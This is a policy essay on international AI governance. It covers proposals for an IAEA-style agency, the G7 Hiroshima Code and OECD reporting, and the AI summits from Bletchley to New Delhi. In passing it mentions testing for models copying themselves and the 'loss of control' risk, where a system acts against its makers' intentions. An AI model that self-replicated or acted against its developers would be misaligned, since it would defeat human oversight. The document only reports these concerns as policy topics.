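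An agency without China would be quite unlike the IAEA. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that governments designed the NPT and its safeguards for rivals as well as friends. It also acknowledges that verification may be harder outside the nuclear field and cites the talks on inspections for biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

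Trager and colleagues proposed a different design that would use almost no foreign inspectors, whereas the IAEA was founded to send its own. Each country would regulate its own companies, an international body would certify the country, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification. Companies would have less reason to fear losing their secrets, but the certifiers would rely on national regulators to be honest.

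### From the Baruch Plan to full inspections

The IAEA took decades to acquire its current powers, and the first attempt at international control was far more radical. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The committee reasoned that inspectors alone could not keep up with rival national programmes.

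Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

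In December 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed an agency to spread civil nuclear technology. The IAEA opened in 1957. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and in the early 1970s the agency agreed on a standard form of full-scope inspections, which cover all the peaceful nuclear material in a country. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the 1997 Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

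Critics such as Law and Sepasspour, cited by Maas and Villalobos, conclude that an agency that takes so long to become effective is no use for a technology that changes every few months. Belfield finds the same timeline encouraging. The IAEA was weak at first, but states strengthened it step by step, and it now has 178 members. An AI agency could also start with modest standards.

The critics have the stronger argument on speed. Between Baruch's speech and the opening of the NPT, four more countries tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them and the United States keep their arsenals. An AI treaty that took 22 years would likewise have to accept whatever the leading countries had built by then. But the history is also a reason not to wait for a complete scheme. Baruch's plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, while the IAEA, which began with a few small reactors, was already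 in place when states later wanted more from it.

### The UN advisory body's answer

In October 2023, Guterres appointed a group of experts to advise him on AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, discussed the idea under the heading "An international AI agency?" but did not recommend creating one. The experts wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce.

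For the time being, they proposed lighter arrangements, mainly a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. OpenAI had stressed their first condition, serious risk. The second also matters for practical reasons, because inspectors can watch a dozen large data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones.

### The idea in 2026

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) noted was a marked change from 2023. But at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he again proposed an international body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

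By July he had a different design. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he called in the Financial Times for a forum under American leadership that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The IAEA's bargain also offers access in exchange for good conduct, the part OpenAI had left out three years earlier, but the IAEA has no counterpart to American leadership.

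France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI, and both Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke. Anthropic had already been urging its rivals towards what Goldstein called an "unprecedented regime of AI arms control" (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for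 global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

In Amodei's sequence, as in the IAEA's growth and Belfield's plan, verification comes after a modest first agreement. Neither executive is reported to have asked for an agency with its own inspectors. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, nevertheless said that states must regulate AI as they had regulated the atom.

The American government had already opposed global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". On the 24th, before meeting Xi Jinping, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

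His refusal matters more than most countries' would, because an AI agency without the United States could not inspect OpenAI or Anthropic.

Pakistan and China also objected. Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology", the complaint Belfield had expected from countries that lost out under a chip agreement. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke against technological cliques and in favour of open models, which anyone can download. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Council that his staff, blocked by the safeguards on closed American models, had used an open Chinese model to fight off a cyberattack. An inspectorate that monitored a few large data centres would have little control over models people had already downloaded.

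The companies also had an interest in the outcome. Howard, one of the critics in Maas and Villalobos's review, warned in 2023 that central control over advanced AI would favour laboratories that were already powerful. Roytburg similarly argued that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei wanted.

The Trump administration did make one proposal with a nuclear precedent. That same week Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the United States had suggested to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. IAEA members agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, months after Chernobyl.

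## The G7 Hiroshima Process and earlier voluntary codes

While Altman, Sunak and Guterres were calling for an international agency in 2023, G7 officials were writing a voluntary code for AI developers. They finished it in about five months and credited the OECD's 2019 AI principles as its basis. But they took more of the text, without saying so, from promises American companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

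### From the Hiroshima summit to the questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. Ministers issued a statement on 7 September, and on 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists eleven principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into eleven actions and adds guidance on each.

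The G7 called on developers to follow the Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct while governments work out "more enduring" rules, and each country may apply the Code in its own way. The G7 also promised to find a way to monitor compliance, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

That promise took more than a year to carry out. Ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 gave the job to the OECD, which tried out a draft questionnaire that summer and launched the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. According to the OECD, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce had helped design it and promised to take part in the first round. All of them filed, though Amazon was six months late.

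The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover the eleven actions. Most questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. Any developer or user of advanced AI can answer if it is based in a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership, or in another country that has signed up to the OECD's AI principles. Chinese companies cannot take part, because China is in none of these groups.

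### Which earlier codes the drafters named and which they copied

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. Each commitment has a counterpart in the G7 Code of Conduct.

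| Action in the Code | Counterpart in the White House commitments |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including by testing before release | Test models inside and outside the company |
| 2. Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses |
| 3. Publish systems' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Publish the same information |
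| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Share information with companies and governments |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | None |
| 6. Invest in security, including for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Protect unreleased model weights |
| 7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Develop the same tools |
| 8. Give priority to research on reducing risks | Give priority to research on societal risks |
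| 9. Develop AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Develop AI for "society's greatest challenges" |
| 10. Support international technical standards | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

The two texts also share phrasing. Under both, developers should report the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their systems. Most of the Code uses "should", but in Actions 1 and 8 organisations "commit" to things, although none had signed the document. That verb makes sense in a list of company promises, so its presence in the Code suggests that the drafters worked from the American text.

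The G7 did not mention the White House commitments in the Code, but others connected the two. In July the Biden administration had said that it wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process, and that it had consulted twenty governments, including every other G7 member (the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). When the Code appeared, Inflection, one of the first seven signatories of the commitments, wrote that it "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House" (Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The shared wording makes it clear that the Code copied the commitments without naming them, unlike most calls for an "IAEA for AI", which name a precedent they do not copy.

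The drafters describe both the Guiding Principles and the Code as building on the OECD AI Principles, which OECD members and several other countries adopted in May 2019. Five of the OECD principles are for people who build or use AI, and cover shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. All seven G7 governments had already agreed to the OECD principles, which probably made them easier to cite as a source than a deal between one government and its own companies.

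Under the Code, business activity also "should be in line with" the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments first agreed the OECD guidelines in 1976 as a set of standards for companies on matters such as labour, the environment and human rights. The Code has no equivalent of their most distinctive feature, a complaints system. Every government that adheres to the guidelines has to run a national contact point, an office to which a union, a charity or a group of villagers can complain that a company has broken them. The office offers mediation and usually publishes a statement at the end.

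The Code does not mention the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which contain eight principles for handling personal data, including security, openness, accountability and limits on collection. Action 11 covers personal data briefly and refers only to "applicable legal frameworks". The guidelines are linked to the Code indirectly, through the 2019 AI principles, whose preamble cites them. Beyond that, an observer might see a resemblance because in both cases governments agreed on a short list of principles for a new technology that crossed borders and left the law for later.

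Action 3 of the G7 Code of Conduct calls for "transparency reports" without referring to earlier transparency reporting. Google began publishing figures on governments' requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and many other technology companies did the same after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance in 2013. In 2022 the OECD opened a website where online platforms could answer standard questions about how they deal with terrorist and violent extremist content. The AI questionnaire that the OECD built three years later is very similar, with voluntary participation, standard questions and public answers. OECD staff may have carried the practice over.

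The OECD's AI questionnaire has no examiners, although the organisation's members regularly examine one another's policies in other areas. Under its 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, examiners visit the country under review and question prosecutors.

### One action, from source to published answer

Action 1, on testing before release, draws partly on the OECD's 2019 principles. It takes from them the aim that systems should be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" and a requirement to keep records that let people trace data and decisions. The principles do not explain how to test systems.

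The method comes from the companies' first promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which was to have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, that is, try to make them do harm. The promise includes five areas to look at:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking
- the use of tools and control of physical systems
- models copying themselves
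- societal harms such as bias

All five are in Action 1 of the G7 code, in the same order. The item on hacking has the same proviso, that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 added nuclear weapons, threats to democracy, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

The Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct covers testing in general terms. Developers should test their models "at several checkpoints", in particular before release, and fix the problems they find. The Code sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

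The OECD then turned the action into question 1c, which asks organisations to describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" and gives red-teaming as an example. An organisation can answer fully without reporting any test results or saying whether a result has ever led it to delay a model.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in some detail how the company tests its models. OpenAI uses both people and automated methods to attack them. Before launching GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to versions of the model over several months. The report also names the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, as partners. Readers have to follow links to OpenAI's own documents to learn what the testers found. GPT-4o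 had been out for eleven months when OpenAI filed the report in April 2025.

Anthropic filed on the same day. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer to 1c is one sentence directing the reader to a section of Anthropic's website, as nearly every other answer does. That website can change after the filing. A later version of the section, on the page *Anthropic's Voluntary Commitments*, lists evaluations, work with outside experts and red-teaming among techniques that the company "may employ".

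The OECD published both answers as they stood. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". Organisations vouch for the accuracy of their own reports. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information or acting against its report, but nobody is assigned to check for this.

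### Who files, and what the reports contain

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. More than 40 organisations have taken part, some of them in both years. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed twice. Meta, one of the original signatories of the White House commitments, has never filed, and neither has xAI.

Many of the other reporting organisations are far from the frontier of AI development. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, has reported twice. Three of the organisations behind the first 24 reports had fewer than ten employees, according to an appendix in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). One of the three, a German consultancy, described in its report how it advises clients. Microsoft's report was the longest, at 60 pages, and Anthropic's was 10 pages.

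Participation seems to follow government encouragement. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process, and none came from France. In 2026 France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire. French organisations then filed ten reports, more than those from any other country. If demand from customers or investors were driving the reporting, the numbers would probably not move with the presidency.

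The OECD (2025) analysed early filings from the first round and concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to examine models. Its analysis relied on what organisations had chosen to report. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 filers, most of them Japanese. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, they found that companies wrote for different readers, including international bodies and policymakers. Interviewees also objected when the researchers suggested ranking or scoring the reports.

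Bogen and colleagues, from two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. Most answers in the reports were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often did not distinguish between what they already did and what they planned. The reports were also hard to compare, because thirteen covered the whole company, ten combined this with material on particular models and one concentrated on the company's models.

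They also found that some developers under heavy public scrutiny gave fewer details than others, despite having the most capacity to provide them, and pointed to their own documents instead. Some answers were vague because many of the questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that shaped the questionnaire, fewer than half had filed a report.

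Writing a report helped companies internally by making staff gather scattered policies, agree who was responsible for what and notice gaps. This effect is plausible for a large firm with many departments, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and from those that chose to take part.

### The new version and the state of the process in late 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It added tick-boxes to some open questions so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. It also distinguished between organisations that develop models, build applications or use them, and added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

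The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By 19 November only about twenty of these appeared in its list of reports. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were not among them. An organisation can lose its listing if it goes more than a year without reporting, and Amazon's only report dated from October 2025. The OECD has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next study from 1 September to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so some of the pledges may yet turn into reports.

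The tick-boxes have made the answers somewhat more useful. Of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September, 26 build or use agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools and data that the agent could reach. These figures give regulators an idea of which practices are common, although they are self-reported.

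Governments have been easier to recruit than companies. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan set up for both G7 members and other countries, had 57 countries and one region when Bogen and colleagues wrote in January 2026. By its meeting in March, it listed 66 countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Joining commits a government to little because the Code is addressed to developers.

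### Whether voluntary codes change anything

One objection to voluntary codes is that companies will keep their promises only while it suits them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that even the leading companies were "retreating from prior commitments". The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. All three had filed Hiroshima reports. The grades do not measure compliance with the Code, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without it, but filing did not prevent a retreat. Companies also made separate safety pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, so any change in their behaviour would be hard to attribute to the Hiroshima Process alone.

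The OECD's older codes have had more time to produce results. Its 1980 privacy guidelines had their main effect through legislation. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 refers to them in its preamble, and New Zealand's act of 1993 was written to be in general accordance with them. Both laws gave regulators the means to act on principles that were voluntary in the guidelines. In the United States, the government asked companies to endorse the guidelines, and well over a hundred did so in the early 1980s. Customers could not enforce these endorsements, and Congress did not pass a general privacy law for business in the following decades. European laws are weaker evidence of the guidelines' influence, because the Council of Europe agreed a binding convention with similar principles in 1981.

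The guidelines for multinational companies show how much a complaint office can add to a voluntary code. In 2015 former workers of Heineken's subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of Congo complained to the Dutch contact point that the company had dismissed them unfairly more than a decade earlier. The office mediated, and in 2017 Heineken agreed to compensate 168 of them. A company that refuses to take part can lose government support. In 2015 Canada withdrew its trade support from the mining company China Gold after the company ignored a complaint about a mine in Tibet.

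Such outcomes are uncommon. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that helps people bring complaints, reviewed 250 of them in 2015 and found that about one in seven had led to any kind of remedy. That figure is low, even allowing for the network's interest in stronger rules and the tendency of complainants to bring hard cases. The system is still better than one in which nobody can bring a complaint.

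The Hiroshima Code's provisions could become law, as those of the privacy guidelines did. The G7 wrote the Code as a stopgap until governments made firmer rules. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to do adversarial testing and report serious incidents. But the Code probably had little to do with those duties, because European lawmakers were negotiating the act when the G7 finished the Code.

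People with a grievance against an AI company can already complain to a national contact point, in the United States and Japan as well as in Europe, that the company has breached the OECD guidelines for multinational companies, which cover technology firms. The company's Hiroshima report could then serve as evidence of what it had said it would do.

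## The Bletchley summit and the meetings that followed

Two days after the G7 published its Code, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Emran Mian, a senior official, told Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same civil servants had worked on both the Code and the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

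### What Bletchley was meant to do

The summit's aim became more modest between June and November 2023. When the UK Government (2023) announced the summit on 7 June, it said that countries, companies and researchers would "agree safety measures" to evaluate and monitor the worst risks. By October Sunak was asking for a shared description of those risks, arguing in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that countries could not hope to address them together without one.

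The organisers also limited the agenda to frontier AI and two dangers, according to the UK Government's guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions. The organisers left bias, misinformation and mass job losses to national governments and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

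Critics thought this was the wrong choice. Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, complained that the summit would not discuss who gains economic power from AI, and the trade union Prospect objected that workers were not represented, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. The organisers made some concessions, adding sessions on elections, crime and bias. In one, government researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class.

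### Who came, and why China was invited

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, including ministers from 28 countries, officials of the European Union, company executives, academics and campaigners, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Some British politicians wanted to exclude China. Sunak replied that no strategy for AI could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Declaration.

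China was not in the session on testing new models that Sunak chaired on the second day. Leaders or representatives of ten countries and the European Union attended, along with AI companies. Wu was in a parallel meeting of ministers, which backed Sunak's proposal for a scientific report. Matt Clifford, the investor who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told the committee that the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" governments only. He said Chinese and Western AI companies had no customers in each other's markets, so each side could test its own companies. He added that China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, because Britain did not cooperate with it on security.

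The first reason no longer holds. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, pointed out at the time that Western customers might one day buy Chinese technology, and by 2026 companies such as Hugging Face were running Chinese models.

In the testing session, governments planned to evaluate frontier models before and after release, and the companies agreed to support this. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Clifford told MPs that any of them could in theory walk away the next day. Around the same time, Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, which was to do much of the testing.

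### What the Declaration committed governments to

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), all the governments present warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and said the companies that develop such models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

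The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies suited to them, which could differ from country to country. They also agreed to cooperate through existing international forums and to meet again in 2024. The declaration gives no deadline for the scientific work or the policies, and sets up no body to follow up on them. Clifford described it as a communiqué that created no formal obligations.

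He also said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. By that standard they did well, but the common text hid real differences. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, participants had a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was, with some alarmed by the possible extinction of humanity and others not.

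Participants also raised stricter ideas but put them off until the next two summits. One was to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Another was to presume a model dangerous, perhaps once it reaches a certain level of capability, until its developer proves otherwise. Others were for governments to test models early in training and to limit how often a system may fail.

The next hosts were not obliged to take these up. When Bell asked whether the Korean and French summits would be about safety, Clifford said that would be "for the hosts" to decide, although both countries had agreed to host on the basis that they would be.

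### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together, six months after the first. Like Bletchley, it had a day for ministers and a separate meeting for a smaller group of leaders, this time online. The leaders named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals for AI. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable, how it would test whether a model was approaching that level, and what it would do to reduce the risk. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if those measures failed. The commitments were a voluntary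 version of the capability threshold that participants had discussed at Bletchley, but each company set its own threshold.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the Seoul commitments as the first safety agreement to include leading developers from so many regions, and argues that the summits strengthened companies' safety teams. Several people close to the summits contributed to the memo, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. The commitments did have a visible effect, though, as about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by early 2025. A firm deadline in front of heads of government probably helped.

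### Paris, February 2025

France dropped "safety" from the name of its meeting, the AI Action Summit. "Action" meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025). One of the five workstreams covered safety, trust and security, and the others covered public-interest AI, work, culture and global governance, Belfield writes. More than 100 countries sent representatives, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, the columnist Parmy Olson reported.

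Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, had called for a World AI Organization that would write binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, but the summit did not create one. France and its partners did act on a related proposal for a public-interest fund, launching a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million.

About 60 countries signed the closing statement, which Olson called vague and almost useless for safety. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China signed, as it had fifteen months earlier at Bletchley,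 when Sunak presented its signature as the summit's great diplomatic success and few people worried about whether the United States would sign.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit. Officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and its trade fair, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). The programme's seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, included science and human capital. India wanted customers for its technology companies, and AI trained on Indian data and hosted in India. It also worried that automation would take work from its outsourcing industry.

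More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States and China. It dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary arrangements for sharing tools and knowledge. Leading companies also promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. The Seoul commitments can require a company to hold a model back, but these promises do not. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

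Safety lost its place in large part because each host was free to set an agenda that suited its own economy. Inviting more countries had a similar effect, because a government with no frontier developer can do little about how models are trained but has good reason to ask for computing power, skills and investment. The change of government in Washington also contributed. In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht argues that the United States and China will decide how to govern AI and will resist outside attempts to set its pace.

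Velasco and colleagues had proposed a remedy before the Paris summit. A core group of about sixteen members, including China, the United States and the European Union, would keep a permanent track on advanced AI, while the host ran a second, more open track on AI's benefits. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next. Chatham House prefers smaller meetings of experts or neighbouring countries, which could try out ideas before taking them to the big summits. The core group would be easier to keep on one subject, but it would still need the United States to want the discussion.

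### Where the format came from

The organisers named some precedents themselves. Sunak cited the IPCC as a precedent for the scientific report. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that the testing agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI. Clifford called the second-day group, which consisted of the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, "G7-plus-plus". The G7 is the best-supported influence on the summits' format, because British officials who had just worked on the G7 process brought its small-group diplomacy with them.

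Others have also compared the summits with the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, the UN climate conferences and the Nuclear Security Summits. Sunak's two speeches and the Declaration mention none of these. Unless better evidence turns up, they are comparisons and not influences, but each helps show what the AI summits can achieve.

### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 they and their colleagues met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They ruled out some experiments and agreed that the rest could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk of each. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

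Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, applied the history of Asilomar to AI a few months before Bletchley. Stilgoe (2023) wrote in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the scientists at Asilomar set the agenda for the rules that would govern them. Senator Ted Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". A 2017 meeting on AI, also at Asilomar, produced principles that Stilgoe considered weak. He wanted the British summit to hear from the people AI would affect.

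Unlike Asilomar, the Bletchley summit was called by governments. The Seoul commitments were closer to the 1975 model, because the developers themselves decided which risks were intolerable. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was one of the earliest of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. It based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, which descend partly from the containment levels of 1976. The important difference is that biologists who ignored the 1976 guidelines could lose public funding, whereas AI companies mostly use private money.

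### The climate conferences

People at the Paris summit freely compared the AI summits to the UN climate meetings. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* records a remark from a session on AI and the news, at a conference that week, that the AI summits "are like the COP Summits". COP stands for Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the countries that have joined the 1992 UN climate convention. That convention provides the climate meetings with most of what the AI summits lack.

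| | Climate conferences | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty in force since 1994, with nearly 200 parties | None; governments sign or decline each statement |
| Staff | A permanent secretariat in Bonn | Each host's own officials |
| Cycle | Every year, with the presidency rotating among UN regions | Gaps of six, nine and twelve months so far |
| Agenda | Carried over from earlier decisions | Chosen by the host |
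| Reporting | Regular national reports on emissions and policies, which experts review | None for governments; companies publish their own frameworks |

The reporting duties matter most, because a government that misses its climate target has usually had to publish the figures that show it. The Bletchley Declaration requires no such reports, so nobody can easily say that a government failed if it signed and then did nothing about frontier AI.

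The climate treaty also makes it harder for the meetings to lose their purpose and for countries to leave. Trade stands surround the climate conference, but ministers cannot turn it into a trade fair because the parties have negotiations to finish. The United States ordered its withdrawal from the climate convention in January 2026, but the convention requires a year's notice, whereas at the Paris AI summit the United States only had to decline to sign the declaration.

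In *After Paris* (2025), Perlo concludes that AI summits should start drafting enforceable agreements early, before scientists agree on the risks, as climate negotiators did. Climate treaties did not stop emissions from rising. He recalls that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries but the United States never ratified it, and that governments needed 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets are not binding.

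His case for an early start is sound, but the parties to the first climate conference in 1995 had already ratified a convention and could agree that its commitments were inadequate. Velasco and colleagues call the AI summits' route a "reverse" one, because the meetings came first and any organisation would have to grow out of them. That made the summits quick to start and attractive to leaders, who could shape them as they liked. It also means that anyone who wants a secretariat must now persuade governments to pay for something they have managed without.

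### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, to stop terrorists from obtaining the material for a bomb. Around fifty countries attended. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The summits worked through voluntary pledges, without a treaty. At Seoul, groups of countries began to offer joint pledges known as "gift baskets", which other countries could join. The pledges did not need everyone's agreement, so a reluctant government could not block the rest.

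Some pledges made at the nuclear security summits produced measurable results. By the last summit, Argentina had removed all its highly enriched uranium and Japan had sent away more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium, as Egel (2016) reports in *The Nuclear Security Summits*. The summits also helped secure enough ratifications for a stronger version of the treaty on protecting nuclear material to enter into force. But they covered only civilian stocks, while about 83 per cent of the world's bomb-usable material was in military hands, and Russia, which held the most, did not attend in 2016.

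The Seoul AI commitments resemble the "gift baskets" of the nuclear security summits, in that willing participants made promises and had until the next summit to keep them. The AI commitments are much harder to check. Inspectors can confirm that uranium has left a country, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, even after it has kept part of its promise by publishing a framework.

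Obama's nuclear security summits were also meant to be temporary. At the last one, governments set up a contact group of the officials who had prepared the meetings and gave action plans to five existing bodies: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships against nuclear terrorism. Egel warned at the time that these bodies would need more money and that politics already threatened the work at the UN and the IAEA.

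She was largely right about the politics. One of the partnerships, which the United States and Russia chaired together, suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The IAEA continued to hold ministerial conferences on nuclear security, but the 2024 conference ended without an agreed declaration. The contact group still exists, the stronger treaty is still in force, and the uranium has not gone back. The results that lasted best, the ratified treaty and the uranium removals, no longer depended on leaders' attention.

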